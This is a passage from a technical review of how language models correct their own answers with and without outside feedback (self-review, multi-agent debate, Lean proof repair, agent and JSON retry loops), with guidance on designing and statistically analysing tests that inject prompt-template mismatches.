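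PAG trains the gate that decides which answers to revise. The 1.5B model learned to flag 65.8% of its wrong answers and only about 9% of its right ones, but revision added only 3.0 points. By the net-gain formula, the model fixed between 12% and 34% of the wrong answers it flagged, depending on how many right ones it spoiled. Finding mistakes was therefore no longer this model's main limit.

When asked to judge its own answers, the same 1.5B model trained with SCoRe recognised only 14.3% of the right ones and 0.4% of the wrong ones. Most of its verdicts were probably unreadable, since a model that always gave a readable verdict would have to be wrong almost every time to score this low. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how well it judges answers.

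SCoRe also doesn't teach a model to defend a right answer against a bad argument. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) applied SCoRe to Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B, and average first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma. They then gave every model the same first answers, each with a counter-argument written by Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the first answer was right and the counter-argument wrong, Qwen kept the right answer 30.6% of the time before SCoRe and 26.9% after it, and Gemma kept it 7.2% of the time before and 7.9% after.

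Abbasloo and Cheng had more success by training models to argue against their own answers and then judge the argument. The Qwen model kept 78.0% of its right answers but accepted 73.4% of valid challenges, compared with 98.4% for SCoRe. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SCoRe, which trains a model to respond to a general request for revision and never shows it a counter-argument.

If the model is told whether its first answer was right, supervised training can work better than Kumar and colleagues found. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 successful revisions of its own answers. Revision then raised the model's AIME 2024 score by 5.0 points, compared with 1.1 before training. The prompt indicated when an answer was wrong, both in training and in this test, so this is correction with feedback.

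Training on the model's current mistakes doesn't guarantee success either. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained Qwen3 models on verified corrections. The models learned to predict the corrections, but none became better at recovering from a partial solution that contained an error. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) suggests one reason training on a model's own errors can fail. A teacher model that supplies the next word after a wrong step may show the student how to continue the error instead of correcting it.

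### Reasoning models without a correction turn

Reasoning models usually learn to check their work within a single response. Reinforcement learning samples the whole response from the current model, so each check follows reasoning that the same model produced. This avoids training on mistakes the model no longer makes, but the checks still rarely change the final answer.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models. They used a language model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the checks after the first answer left it unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

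Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer. Its accuracy rose by 7.7 points in a 7B model and 4.6 points in a 32B model, while the contribution of later checks grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned two ordinary models on sets of solutions, varying the share that contained a successful correction. After a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B's next answer was right 5.0% of the time when none of the training solutions contained such a correction and 5.3% when all of them did.

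Correction examples may work better much earlier in training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) pretrained models on artificial maths problems whose solutions contained mistakes followed immediately by corrections. These models were more accurate than models pretrained on the same amount of error-free text, and they needed no review prompt. Adding the corrections later through light fine-tuning didn't help significantly, but retraining all the weights on enough examples did.

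Kang and colleagues counted only checks made after a first possible answer, so they missed any mistake that a model fixes on the way there. Their results therefore don't rule out self-correction in reasoning models, which recovered well from many of the errors planted partway through a solution. These models seem to avoid the mismatch between old and new mistakes, but they usually keep an answer once they have reached it.

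## Correction with outside feedback in agents, theorem provers and multi-stage pipelines

An outside check can give a model evidence that its answer is wrong, which the model lacks when it reviews its own work. The model must still turn that evidence into an output that the next stage accepts. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested these two requirements separately in *Diagnosis Before Recovery*. Giving an agent a diagnosis of its failures did not improve its performance until they also shortened the list of actions it could choose from.

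### A diagnosis the agent couldn't act on

The test used 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each step, the environment lists the commands it will currently accept, and the agent (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) chooses one. The agent has 50 steps to finish each task. A language model had diagnosed invalid actions as the main problem, based on summaries of failed practice runs.

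Wang and colleagues built two remedies. One is a recovery prompt with guidance on what the task requires and how to act. The other is a program that scores every permitted command by how well it fits the goal and the stage of the task, then shows the agent only the top 12. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| List of permitted actions | Without recovery prompt | With recovery prompt |
|---|---|---|
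| Full list | 53 | 52 |
| Top 12 only | 58 | 119 |

The prompt alone lost one task and the short list alone gained five, both small enough to be noise in a single run. Together they gained 66. The interaction is the effect of the prompt with the short list minus its effect with the full list:

(119 − 58) − (52 − 53) = 62 tasks, or 46.3 percentage points

With the full list, the recovery prompt also raised invalid actions per episode from 1.709 to 2.507. With the short list, in a similar run that solved 121 tasks, the number fell to 0.575. Wang and colleagues conclude that the prompt led the agent to attempt sensible steps that the environment couldn't execute. In an invented example, an agent correctly realises that a mug has to be clean and writes "wash the mug", but the task doesn't move forward because the environment accepts only "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1", and only when the agent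 is at the sink holding the mug.

But invalid actions can't be the whole explanation. The agent with the prompt and the full list took about 35 steps per episode, so more than 90% of its actions were valid, and it still failed 82 tasks. The short list also removes commands that are valid but useless. When the researchers gave a different agent 12 permitted commands chosen at random, its success rate fell from 54% to 25%, so the ranking adds knowledge of the task. That knowledge wasn't enough by itself, since always executing the top-ranked command without a model solved only about 40% of tasks. The recovery prompt was also designed for the short list, which makes its failure with the full list less surprising.

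### Proof-checker messages and fresh attempts

Theorem proving is well suited to measuring what feedback adds, because a program checks whether each proof is correct. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested two models using Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, on 167 difficult competition problems, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialised model, on 137 of those problems.

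For each problem, they chose one failed proof by the tested model and varied the contents of the next prompt. The model then made four independent attempts under each condition. The table shows how many problems it solved at least once. Every prompt told the model to produce a correct, complete proof, and all but the first also said that an earlier attempt had failed.

| Added to the prompt | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
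|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh attempt) | 45 | 34 |
| Notice of failure | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and compiler error | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and its compiler error | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and an error from another problem | 27 | 12 |
| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

When the failed proof was in the prompt, adding its compiler error more than doubled the number of problems Qwen solved. A similar error message from another problem helped much less. But even the proof's own error only brought Qwen back to roughly the level of a fresh attempt from the instruction alone. Counting individual attempts, 106 of 668 succeeded with the proof and error, compared with 110 with the instruction alone.

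Most of the harm came from showing a model its own failed proof. Qwen copied that proof exactly in 16.6% of attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover did so in 60.8%. Showing a failed proof of a different theorem caused almost no copying and little or no harm.

The compiler errors that helped Qwen were mostly about syntax. In 50 problems, the failed proof used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language that the checker rejects. Adding the error raised the number solved from 8 to 25 on these problems, compared with 10 to 15 on the other 117. This repaired an output-side mismatch, although Li and Li chose the subgroup after the main experiment. Fresh attempts still solved more of the 50 problems (31).

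DeepSeek-Prover's errors were less useful, possibly because they left out information needed to fix the proofs. In 18 of its failed proofs, the error was an unknown identifier, and all 18 identifiers were names from the 2024 version of Lean's mathematics library that the library's maintainers have since changed. The error message marks the old name as wrong but doesn't give the new one.

Li and Li also ran longer loops, in which a model could make up to 64 attempts on each of 11 problems, with ten runs per problem. By the end, repair using failed proofs and errors had succeeded in 44.5% of Qwen's runs, compared with an estimated 62.8% for fresh attempts. With so few problems, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from a 41.8-point loss with repair to a 5.3-point gain. The loss was much clearer for DeepSeek-Prover, which succeeded in 24.5% of runs with repair and 75.3% with fresh attempts.

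Equal numbers of attempts don't use equal numbers of tokens. A repair attempt by Qwen used about 9,100 input tokens on average because the prompt contained earlier attempts, while a fresh attempt used 115. When each method was allowed 200,000 tokens per run, repair was 25.9 points behind fresh attempts for Qwen and 73.5 points behind for DeepSeek-Prover. Counting only generated tokens favours repair, but even then the two methods were level for Qwen at 20,000 tokens, and repair was 28.2 points behind for DeepSeek-Prover at 5,000. The study therefore found no advantage for repair under any of these measures. Both models ran without curated histories or library search, which have improved iterative repair in other systems.

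### A template fault that could pass for a weak prover

In an early run of DeepSeek-Prover, the tokenizer did not match the chat template, and the outputs were unparseable. Li and Li discarded that run and replaced it with one that includes a tokenizer check.

Without that discovery, the fault could easily have looked like a lack of ability. The scoring rules count an unparseable output as a failed attempt, just like a readable proof with a gap. A low score would have been believable for a small model on hard problems, and so would the conclusion that the model couldn't learn from compiler errors. The repair loop would have strengthened that impression, because every retry would have used the same faulty template.

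Another parsing fault remained in the test set. In 30 of the problems, the theorem statement uses notation that the library no longer accepts, so all 6,360 attempts at them failed with the same error, whatever proof the model wrote. These problems entered the test set because the researchers selected for low success rates, which unreadable problems have regardless of difficulty. Without them, Qwen's score on fresh attempts rises from 27% to 33% and DeepSeek-Prover's from 25% to 32%. Removing them doesn't change which prompt scores higher in any comparison, since all 30 score zero under every prompt.

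The checker had also accepted some invalid proofs. Lean lets the placeholder "sorry" stand in for a missing argument and only issues a warning, which the original scoring program missed. An audit of 3,197 accepted proofs rejected 224, all by Qwen. All but seven of these came from prompts that didn't show a failed proof, so the mistake had made fresh attempts look better than they were. Li and Li then rechecked all 7,217 accepted proofs they kept, and all passed.

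### When another round of review lowers accuracy

In many pipelines, the next stage is another model rather than a proof checker. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, studied two such arrangements. In one, three copies of a model answer a question and then read each other's answers over several rounds. In the other, a single model reviews its own answer. Neither has any outside information about which answers are right. The researchers use two measures:

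- The detection rate is the share of answers that the model changes after reading them.
- The miscorrection rate is the share of those changes that end in a wrong answer.

In the debates, the detection rate ranged from 1.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard maths problems to 21.0% for GPT-4.1 on AIME. The miscorrection rate was between 53% and 94% across both arrangements. Nilayam and colleagues argue that extra rounds or agents can't raise expected accuracy as long as most changes end in wrong answers.

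A high miscorrection rate doesn't necessarily lower accuracy, because changing one wrong answer to another doesn't affect accuracy. GPT-4.1 had a miscorrection rate of 84% on AIME, but its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2% over the debate. Most of its first answers were wrong, so it had few correct ones to lose. The researchers suggest that majority voting produced most of the gain.

As the net-gain formula shows, a review lowers accuracy when it changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to GPQA Diamond, its accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%. It changed 21.7% of its answers, and 34.1% of those changes ended in a right answer. These corrections added about 7.4 points, so changes from right to wrong must have removed about 9.4. The model corrected about 22% of its wrong answers and changed only about 14% of its right answers to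 wrong ones, but accuracy fell because it started with about twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

By this calculation, which ignores a small number of unreadable replies, changes to right answers must have made up about 43% of all changes in this test. That conflicts with the paper's statement that they make up less than 2%.

Some of the "detections" are only format changes. The scoring program compares the text of the two answers after limited clean-up, so it counts a change from 12π to 37.7 as a detection. On the hard maths problems, a more lenient comparison raised final accuracy by 2.7 to 6.7 points, and an exact text match lowered it by 5.3 to 8.6 points. Gemini gained more than GPT-4.1 from lenient scoring because it more often wrote answers in unusual forms. The miscorrection rate stayed above 50% under every scoring method, so format changes don't explain most of the wrong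 corrections.

### Retry loops for invalid output

A common way to handle invalid JSON is to validate each reply and send the error back to the model. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested this approach with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in a three-stage pipeline that identified entities, gathered facts and answered a question. Each stage had its schema in the prompt and allowed up to three retries. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed validation.

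A run with no failures takes three calls, the minimum, with one per stage. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 calls per run and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96, more than two and a half times the minimum.

The most common fault was a markdown code fence around the JSON, which accounted for 681 of the failures. Removing the fence made only 48.0% of these replies (about 327) valid. The others broke another rule, usually a limit on the length of a field, but the parser stopped at the fence and reported only invalid JSON. A model that removed the fence in response would fail again for a reason missing from the first error message. A program that strips fences before validation would have accepted the 327 replies with no extra call and exposed the second fault in the rest immediately.

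If attempts failed independently at the overall rate of 28%, about 0.6% of stages would still be failing after four attempts. In practice, a model may repeat the same error, particularly if the message doesn't contain the information needed to fix it. Verma didn't compare different messages, but Ray and Goyal (2026) did in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, using 50 small text games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran the plan and rejected any command the game didn't allow. The model had four calls per game.

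| Feedback after a rejected plan | Qwen 14B: games won | Qwen 14B: total calls | Llama 8B: games won | Llama 8B: total calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original error message | 14 | 164 | 8 | 179 |
| Position of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 155 | 9 | 174 |
| The same and up to 12 permitted commands, in prose | 35 | 147 | 29 | 161 |
| The same and up to 12 permitted commands, in JSON | 36 | 130 | 29 | 149 |

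Almost all the gain came from the list of permitted commands. More calls didn't make up for leaving it out. In a subset of 15 games with the original message, Qwen won 4 and Llama won 2, whether they had four calls or eight.

The results also show that a valid plan can still fail to win the game. With the original message, 35 of Qwen's 50 games ended with an invalid action. When the message listed the permitted commands in prose, only 2 did, but another 13 ended without a win even though the final plan contained no invalid action. The list probably helped Qwen choose the right command as well as write a valid one, because in a game that takes two steps to win, a dozen permitted commands may well include the winning one.

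Feedback also can't repair a fault that the check doesn't cover. In a small coding experiment, all 15 of Qwen's first programs passed the one visible test, so the loop stopped, but one of them failed the hidden tests.

### Matching the feedback to the mismatch

When a model's output does not match the format a parser expects, an error message that shows the accepted format can help the model produce valid output. Only asking the model to reconsider does not tell it which format to use.

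*Simulate to Generalize* (2026), a method for generating training data for agents that call software tools, handles format failures and content failures separately in its retry loop. After a format failure, the feedback gives the exact error and restates the two acceptable formats. After a content failure, it lists the issues that a language-model judge found. Each kind of failure has its own retry limit, so formatting problems can't use up the attempts meant for content.

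An example can show the expected format even more directly than an error message. On a task that required exact financial formulas, the agent tested by Wang and colleagues often found the right evidence but added prose or extra fields. Its accuracy was 8% without examples, 96% with one retrieved example and 99% with two. Using 16 examples brought no further gain. The researchers report only accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from learning how to do the task rather than how to format the answer.

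Sources disagree on whether a retry should include the rejected output. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a guide to combining models with rule-based programs, recommends including it along with the rule it broke, because a model at temperature zero gives the same reply to the same input. But *Failing to Explore* (2026), a study of search tasks, found that silent retries worked better than error messages, since models often repeated an invalid query when the message included it. The copied proofs in Lean and the malformed identifiers that Kimi K2 seemed to copy from earlier turns are also evidence against including the output. Including it makes most sense when the fault is small and the rest is worth keeping, such as a misspelled key in a long JSON object, though none of these studies tested this by varying the output's length.

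If the content is already right, the pipeline can limit the repair to the final answer. *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching documents. A diagnostic model sorts each failure into one of four types. For a format error, the system rewrites only the answer, and for the other types it returns to the first faulty step of reasoning or search. Across six combinations of model and agent, this repaired 12.4% to 22.5% of failed runs, compared with 6.9% to 16.6% for starting again. The test included only runs that the reference answers had already shown to be wrong, so it did not measure how often the method would make a correct answer wrong.

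Feedback to the model does not remove input-side or history mismatches. A retry loop can even hide them if some attempts happen to succeed, because the only sign of them is then a higher number of calls.

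## How to design and read a test with injected mismatches

Accuracy can rise after a correction step because the model found its mistake, made its answer easier to read, or just had another try. To separate these explanations, a tester can inject a mismatch, hold everything else fixed, and compare several kinds of follow-up.

### Crossing the prompt with the follow-up

The basic design pairs each of two generation prompts, matched and mismatched, with each of six follow-ups, which makes 12 conditions. Suppose a pipeline answers 400 maths questions, each under all 12 conditions. The matched prompt uses the model's native template, and the mismatched prompt leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

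| Follow-up | What happens after the first reply | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | The pipeline's extractor reads the reply | The cost of the mismatch |
| Re-reading | A better extractor reads the same reply | Right answers that the first extractor missed |
| New attempt | The model answers again without seeing its first reply | The benefit of another try |
| Format reminder | The model sees its reply and the required format | The benefit of restating the instruction |
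| Intrinsic self-correction | The model looks for mistakes in its reply | The benefit of review |
| Validator feedback | The model sees its reply and an error message | The benefit of outside information |

The tester should generate the first replies once and start every follow-up from them, so that chance differences between first replies don't affect the comparison. The model and decoding settings stay the same throughout, and every follow-up that calls the model gets the same limit on new tokens. The review prompt should state the required format in the same words as the reminder, so that the two conditions differ only in the request to look for mistakes.

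The tester also has to decide in advance which template to use for the follow-up request that asks the model to review its answer. Using the same faulty template is the realistic choice, while using the correct one tests whether the model can repair the damage after someone has fixed the fault. The rule for choosing the final answer must be the same in every condition and must not depend on the reference answer. For example, the second reply could always replace the first, or replace it only when the first is unreadable.

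For each reply, the tester records whether the pipeline can parse it and, separately, whether it contains the right answer. A person or a lenient judge has to make the second judgement, since the pipeline's extractor can't find an answer in a reply it can't parse. Every question stays in the denominator, including those that end in a refusal, a timeout or a reply cut off by the token limit.

### How much of the loss comes back

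Suppose the test gives these accuracies:

| Generation prompt | No follow-up | After self-correction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 80% | 79% | −1 point |
| Mismatched | 50% | 74% | +24 points |

The recovery ratio is the share of the lost accuracy that the correction restores:

recovery ratio = (corrected − mismatched) / (matched − mismatched) = (74 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 80%

Here "corrected" means the mismatched prompt followed by correction. The ratio ignores what the same correction does when nothing is wrong with the prompt. The difference-in-differences subtracts that effect:

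(74 − 50) − (79 − 80) = 25 points

Correction therefore helped the mismatched prompt by 25 points more than the matched one, but it may not have addressed the mismatch. A review that fixes 10% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones, whatever the prompt, would lower the matched score from 80% to 78% and raise the mismatched score from 50% to 52.5%. The difference-in-differences would be 4.5 points, only because the mismatched condition started with more wrong answers. Reporting the fix and break rates for each prompt shows whether this is happening.

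The re-reading condition can change the conclusion. If a better extractor raises the mismatched score from 50% to 72% without any new text from the model, re-reading recovers 22 of the 30 lost points. Self-correction, which reaches 74%, then adds only 2 points beyond re-reading. For a fair comparison, the better extractor should also read the revised replies and the matched ones. If it finds more right answers in the revised replies than the original extractor did, self-correction adds more than 2 points.

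The recovery ratio becomes unstable when the mismatch lowers accuracy only slightly. If the mismatch lowers accuracy by 3 points and correction restores 2, the ratio is 67%, but a one-point error in the matched score would change it to 50% or 100%. The tester should therefore report the gains in points beside the ratio. To get an interval for either measure, the tester can draw 400 questions at random with replacement, recalculate all four accuracies from that draw, and repeat this at least a thousand times.

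### Choosing and grading the mismatches

The matched prompt also needs checking, because a fault in it would make the mismatch look less harmful. Chat Bricks' *Verification & correctness*, the manual for a template library, recommends checking that the prompt's text matches the official template's output byte for byte and that the token IDs are identical. The token comparison catches a duplicate start marker that the tokenizer adds to correct text. The manual recommends repeating both comparisons on a four-turn conversation that includes a tool call, which is where Kimi K2's history faults appeared. These checks show only that the prompt follows the official template. For a base model such as Qwen2.5-Math, the tester also needs to check whether that template suits the model.

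A tester can copy mismatches from real faults or invent them. Real ones, such as those that affected K2, show how much harm a known fault does, but there are few of them, and developers may already have changed their software to tolerate them. Invented mismatches are easier to vary in small steps. For example, a tester could alter the markers in one, two or four earlier turns and see whether accuracy falls steadily or drops suddenly at some point.

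*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B with increasing numbers of typos, spaces, line breaks or quotation marks in the question text of each prompt. More typos lowered accuracy fairly steadily. Extra spaces and line breaks had little effect, whereas quotation marks caused sharper drops at higher doses. A test at a single dose would have missed these differences.

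Each mismatch should first appear alone, so that the tester knows its separate cost. Combinations then show whether faults make each other worse:

interaction = drop with both − drop with A alone − drop with B alone

If mismatch A alone lowers the score by 5 points, B alone lowers it by 8 and the two together lower it by 25, the interaction is the 12 points beyond their sum. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions for Qwen3-8B, some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than any single change did. The order of the two changes also affected the result.

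Testing every combination quickly becomes expensive. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of social bias, crossed three wordings of each of three prompt components with two arrangements, which produced 54 versions of every prompt. The researchers limited this experiment to three models because of the cost. With four faults that can each be present or absent, the design above would need 16 generation prompts and 96 conditions. It makes more sense to test the faults one at a time and then add the combinations that occur in practice, such as K2's.

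The mismatch must not change the task. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* reworded only the text around the benchmark's own text. When the question does change, Romanou and colleagues require that the right answer stay the same and that the prompt keep everything needed to find it. They had a language model check 100 examples of every change on every benchmark, and three experts check smaller samples of the four riskiest changes. The crucial information was still there in 99.8% of the judged cases. For generated paraphrases, *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) adds a second model that discards any version whose meaning has changed. A template fault doesn't change the question, but it can change the task by deleting a format instruction or an earlier message.

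### A harmless change as a control

Even a harmless edit changes some answers. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. A plain paraphrase of one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias. When Yang and colleagues applied this kind of control to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance.

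They recommend matching the size of the two edits. In their main control, a paraphrase changes about the same share of tokens as the edit under study. A test of prompt mismatch can similarly add a neutral sentence of the same length as the faulty text, or make an equally small change to the system message. The tester should also run the matched prompt twice unchanged. The three comparisons show how much answers vary by chance, how much they vary after any edit, and how much more they vary after the mismatch.

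### Reporting matched, average and worst cases

*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) is a good example of how to present the results. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one. It uses questions with known answers to set a threshold so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90%. That guarantee depends on calibrating and using the model under the same conditions.

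The audit varied temperature and numerical precision, not prompts. It covered eight small models, four datasets and 12 combinations of the two settings. The table shows how often the set contained the right answer when the model ran at low precision and a temperature of 0.5. "Matched" means calibration under those settings. The other columns give the average and worst results across the 11 other calibrations, averaged over the models.

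| Dataset | Matched | Average mismatch | Worst mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple-choice questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

A reader who saw only the matched column would conclude that the method works equally well on all three datasets. Averages over models can also hide differences between them. On DBpedia-14, the average result under mismatch was 94.6% for one model, which was almost unaffected, and 79.5% for another, which fell well below the target.

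Doula and Mühlhäuser advise researchers to state which deployment they have in mind, and this advice also applies to prompts. If the operator controls the template, the matched score is the right score to report. If a known share of requests goes through a faulty template, a weighted average is better. For example, if accuracy is 50% on 10% of requests and 80% on the rest, overall accuracy is 77%. When nobody knows which template a provider uses, the worst-case score matters most.

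The audit is less convincing about which setting caused the damage. To isolate precision, Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed the temperature in use at 0.5 and averaged over the three levels of precision. But their definition of the mismatch average still included calibrations at other temperatures. The MMLU-Pro average hardly changed, at 64.8%, which suggests that temperature caused most of the damage. A clean test of precision would keep the temperature the same in calibration and in use.

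### Separate tests of the generation and judge prompts

A pipeline that uses a model as judge or validator can have a fault in the generation prompt, which can change what the model writes, or in the judge's prompt, which changes only the measurement. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested the two prompts separately in *Critical or Compliant?*, a study of step-by-step explanations for moral judgements about images.

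GPT-5.2 explained its judgements under three wordings of the generation prompt, with 50 scenarios each. A judge found errors in 23% of the explanations under the original prompt, 26% under a paraphrase and 19% under a prompt with strict instructions to stay with the evidence. Neither 23% nor 19% of 50 is a whole number, so these figures may be averages of several judgements. With samples this small, the differences could easily be due to chance.

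For the judge's prompt, they kept the explanations fixed and used ones that were either sound or contained a known type of planted error.

| Judge's prompt | Sound explanations flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for any factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Defines the three error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Also stresses missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

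Rewording the judge's prompt changed the detection of omissions by 59 points. The table also casts doubt on the first experiment, which used the prompt that defines the error types. A judge that flags 20% of sound explanations would report an error rate of about 20% for a model that made no errors, which is close to the 19% to 26% that Park and colleagues found. A tester therefore needs to know the judge's false alarm rate to interpret an error rate. That rate may differ for ordinary explanations, because the sound ones used here had been carefully screened.

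Testing the generation prompt and the judge prompt separately doesn't show how they interact. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared judging prompts across several judge models. Prompting strategy explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, the judge model explained 8.7%, and the interaction between them explained 5.6%, so a strategy that helped one judge could do little for another. A mismatch test can measure both the separate effects and the interaction with four conditions, which pair matched and mismatched generation prompts with matched and mismatched judge prompts.

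A small pilot can show where more conditions are worth the cost. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much prompts, judges, temperature and repeated runs each contribute to the uncertainty of a score. On 141 replies from a safety benchmark, the choice of judge mattered most and prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the original cost.

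Messing treats harmless rewordings as random draws from all the prompts a tester might have written. He advises against treating the output format this way, because a new format can change how the pipeline parses the answer. A mismatch should therefore have its own column in the results instead of being averaged in with other prompts.

### Counting fixed and broken answers

Suppose a correction step fixes 24 out of 400 answers and breaks 12, raising accuracy by 3 percentage points. McNemar's test uses only the 36 answers that changed between right and wrong. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts this test to language models. If the correction had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a break. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 12, in either direction, would then have a probability of 0.065, so the gain could be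 due to chance.

The choice of test matters when the p-value is this close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The chi-square version of McNemar's test, which approximates the exact probabilities, gives (24 − 12)² / 36 = 4 and a p-value of 0.046. A one-sided test gives 0.033. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they only want to know whether compressing a model has made it worse. A correction step can help or harm, so it needs a two-sided test. If the same rates held for 800 questions, with 48 fixes and 24 breaks, the p-value would fall below 0.01.

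Pairing the answers to each question before and after makes the test much more sensitive. The standard error of the 3-point gain is about 1.5 points with pairing. It would be about 3.5 points with two separate sets of 400 questions and an accuracy near 50%.

Comparing each of five follow-ups with no follow-up takes five tests, which makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. The Holm correction compensates by requiring the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, used the Holm correction with exact McNemar tests to study models that translate problems into formal code for a solver.

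Their results show why fixes and breaks should be counted separately. When a model reviewed its own code, it broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct. DRAGO, a system that uses fixed rules to find faults and accepts a rewrite only if it reduces them, broke 1.3%. Average accuracy was 12.9 points higher with DRAGO than without repair, and 8.7 points higher than with self-review. Self-review therefore gained about 4 points over no repair, despite the specifications it broke. Some of that gain may have come from solver error messages, which the model also received during self-review when the code failed to run. DRAGO changes both the feedback and the rule for accepting a rewrite, so a test of validator feedback should vary these two separately.

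### Repeated sampling

A model can answer the same question differently each time, and Kübler and colleagues note that this happens even at temperature zero, because hardware and batching cause small numerical differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. With N questions and K replies per question in each condition, the uncertainty of a paired difference is

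standard error = √[(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N]

Repeated sampling reduces only the prediction noise, which was the larger part of the noise in most of Wang's comparisons. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models with one reply per problem can detect differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding repeated sampling lowers it to between 2 and 4.

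If a test collects five replies to each of 400 questions, the tester should average the replies to each question and then compare the averages question by question, because the 2,000 replies are not independent. A paired t-test or resampling whole questions will work, but McNemar's test no longer applies directly, because a question's score can now fall between right and wrong.

### Held-out formats and checks on the extractor

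A tester who develops the better extractor and the wording of the reminder on the test formats will overestimate how well they work. For example, an extractor developed to strip code fences might fail on a format with XML tags. It is safer to develop both on some formats and questions, freeze everything, and run the final test on different ones.

The worst-case score should also come from held-out questions. A search such as FormatSpread can find the format with the lowest score, but the lowest of many scores is low partly by chance. If 12 formats all had a true accuracy of 80% and each ran on its own 400 questions, the best and worst scores would differ by about 6.5 points on average. Choosing the worst format on one half of the questions and measuring it on the other half removes this bias.

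Extraction errors matter most when they differ between conditions. Suppose the model gets 80% of the questions right under both prompts. If the extractor misses 2% of the right answers under the matched prompt and 10% under the mismatched one, the scores will be 78.4% and 72%. The extractor causes the entire apparent loss of 6.4 points. People should therefore check a sample of readable and unreadable replies from every condition, without knowing which condition each came from. When a reply stops before its answer, a forced continuation like the one Chen and colleagues used can be a further check.

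The judge model also needs checking. Hua and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with a second judge and found similar scores overall. But the standard deviation of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores across prompts was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

Faulty questions can also limit scores in a way that looks like a model's failure. Vaccarino and colleagues found that 58 of the 300 planning problems in their sample didn't match their reference solutions, because of errors in how the benchmark produced the text. No model could have scored above 80.7% except by luck. In a recovery test, such items lower both the matched and the corrected scores, and a tester may mistake the lower scores for damage that correction can't repair.

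### Conclusions the results don't support

The validity rate can fall when the model reasons as well as before, or hold steady when it reasons worse. Separate records of validity and correctness distinguish these cases, and they also show how much of the change in results comes from content and how much from format.

Recovery isn't evidence that the model understood its mistake. The tester can credit a gain to review only if self-correction beats re-reading, the new attempt and the reminder on the same questions. The tester should also compare the number of tokens used, in case the review helped only by letting the model reason for longer.

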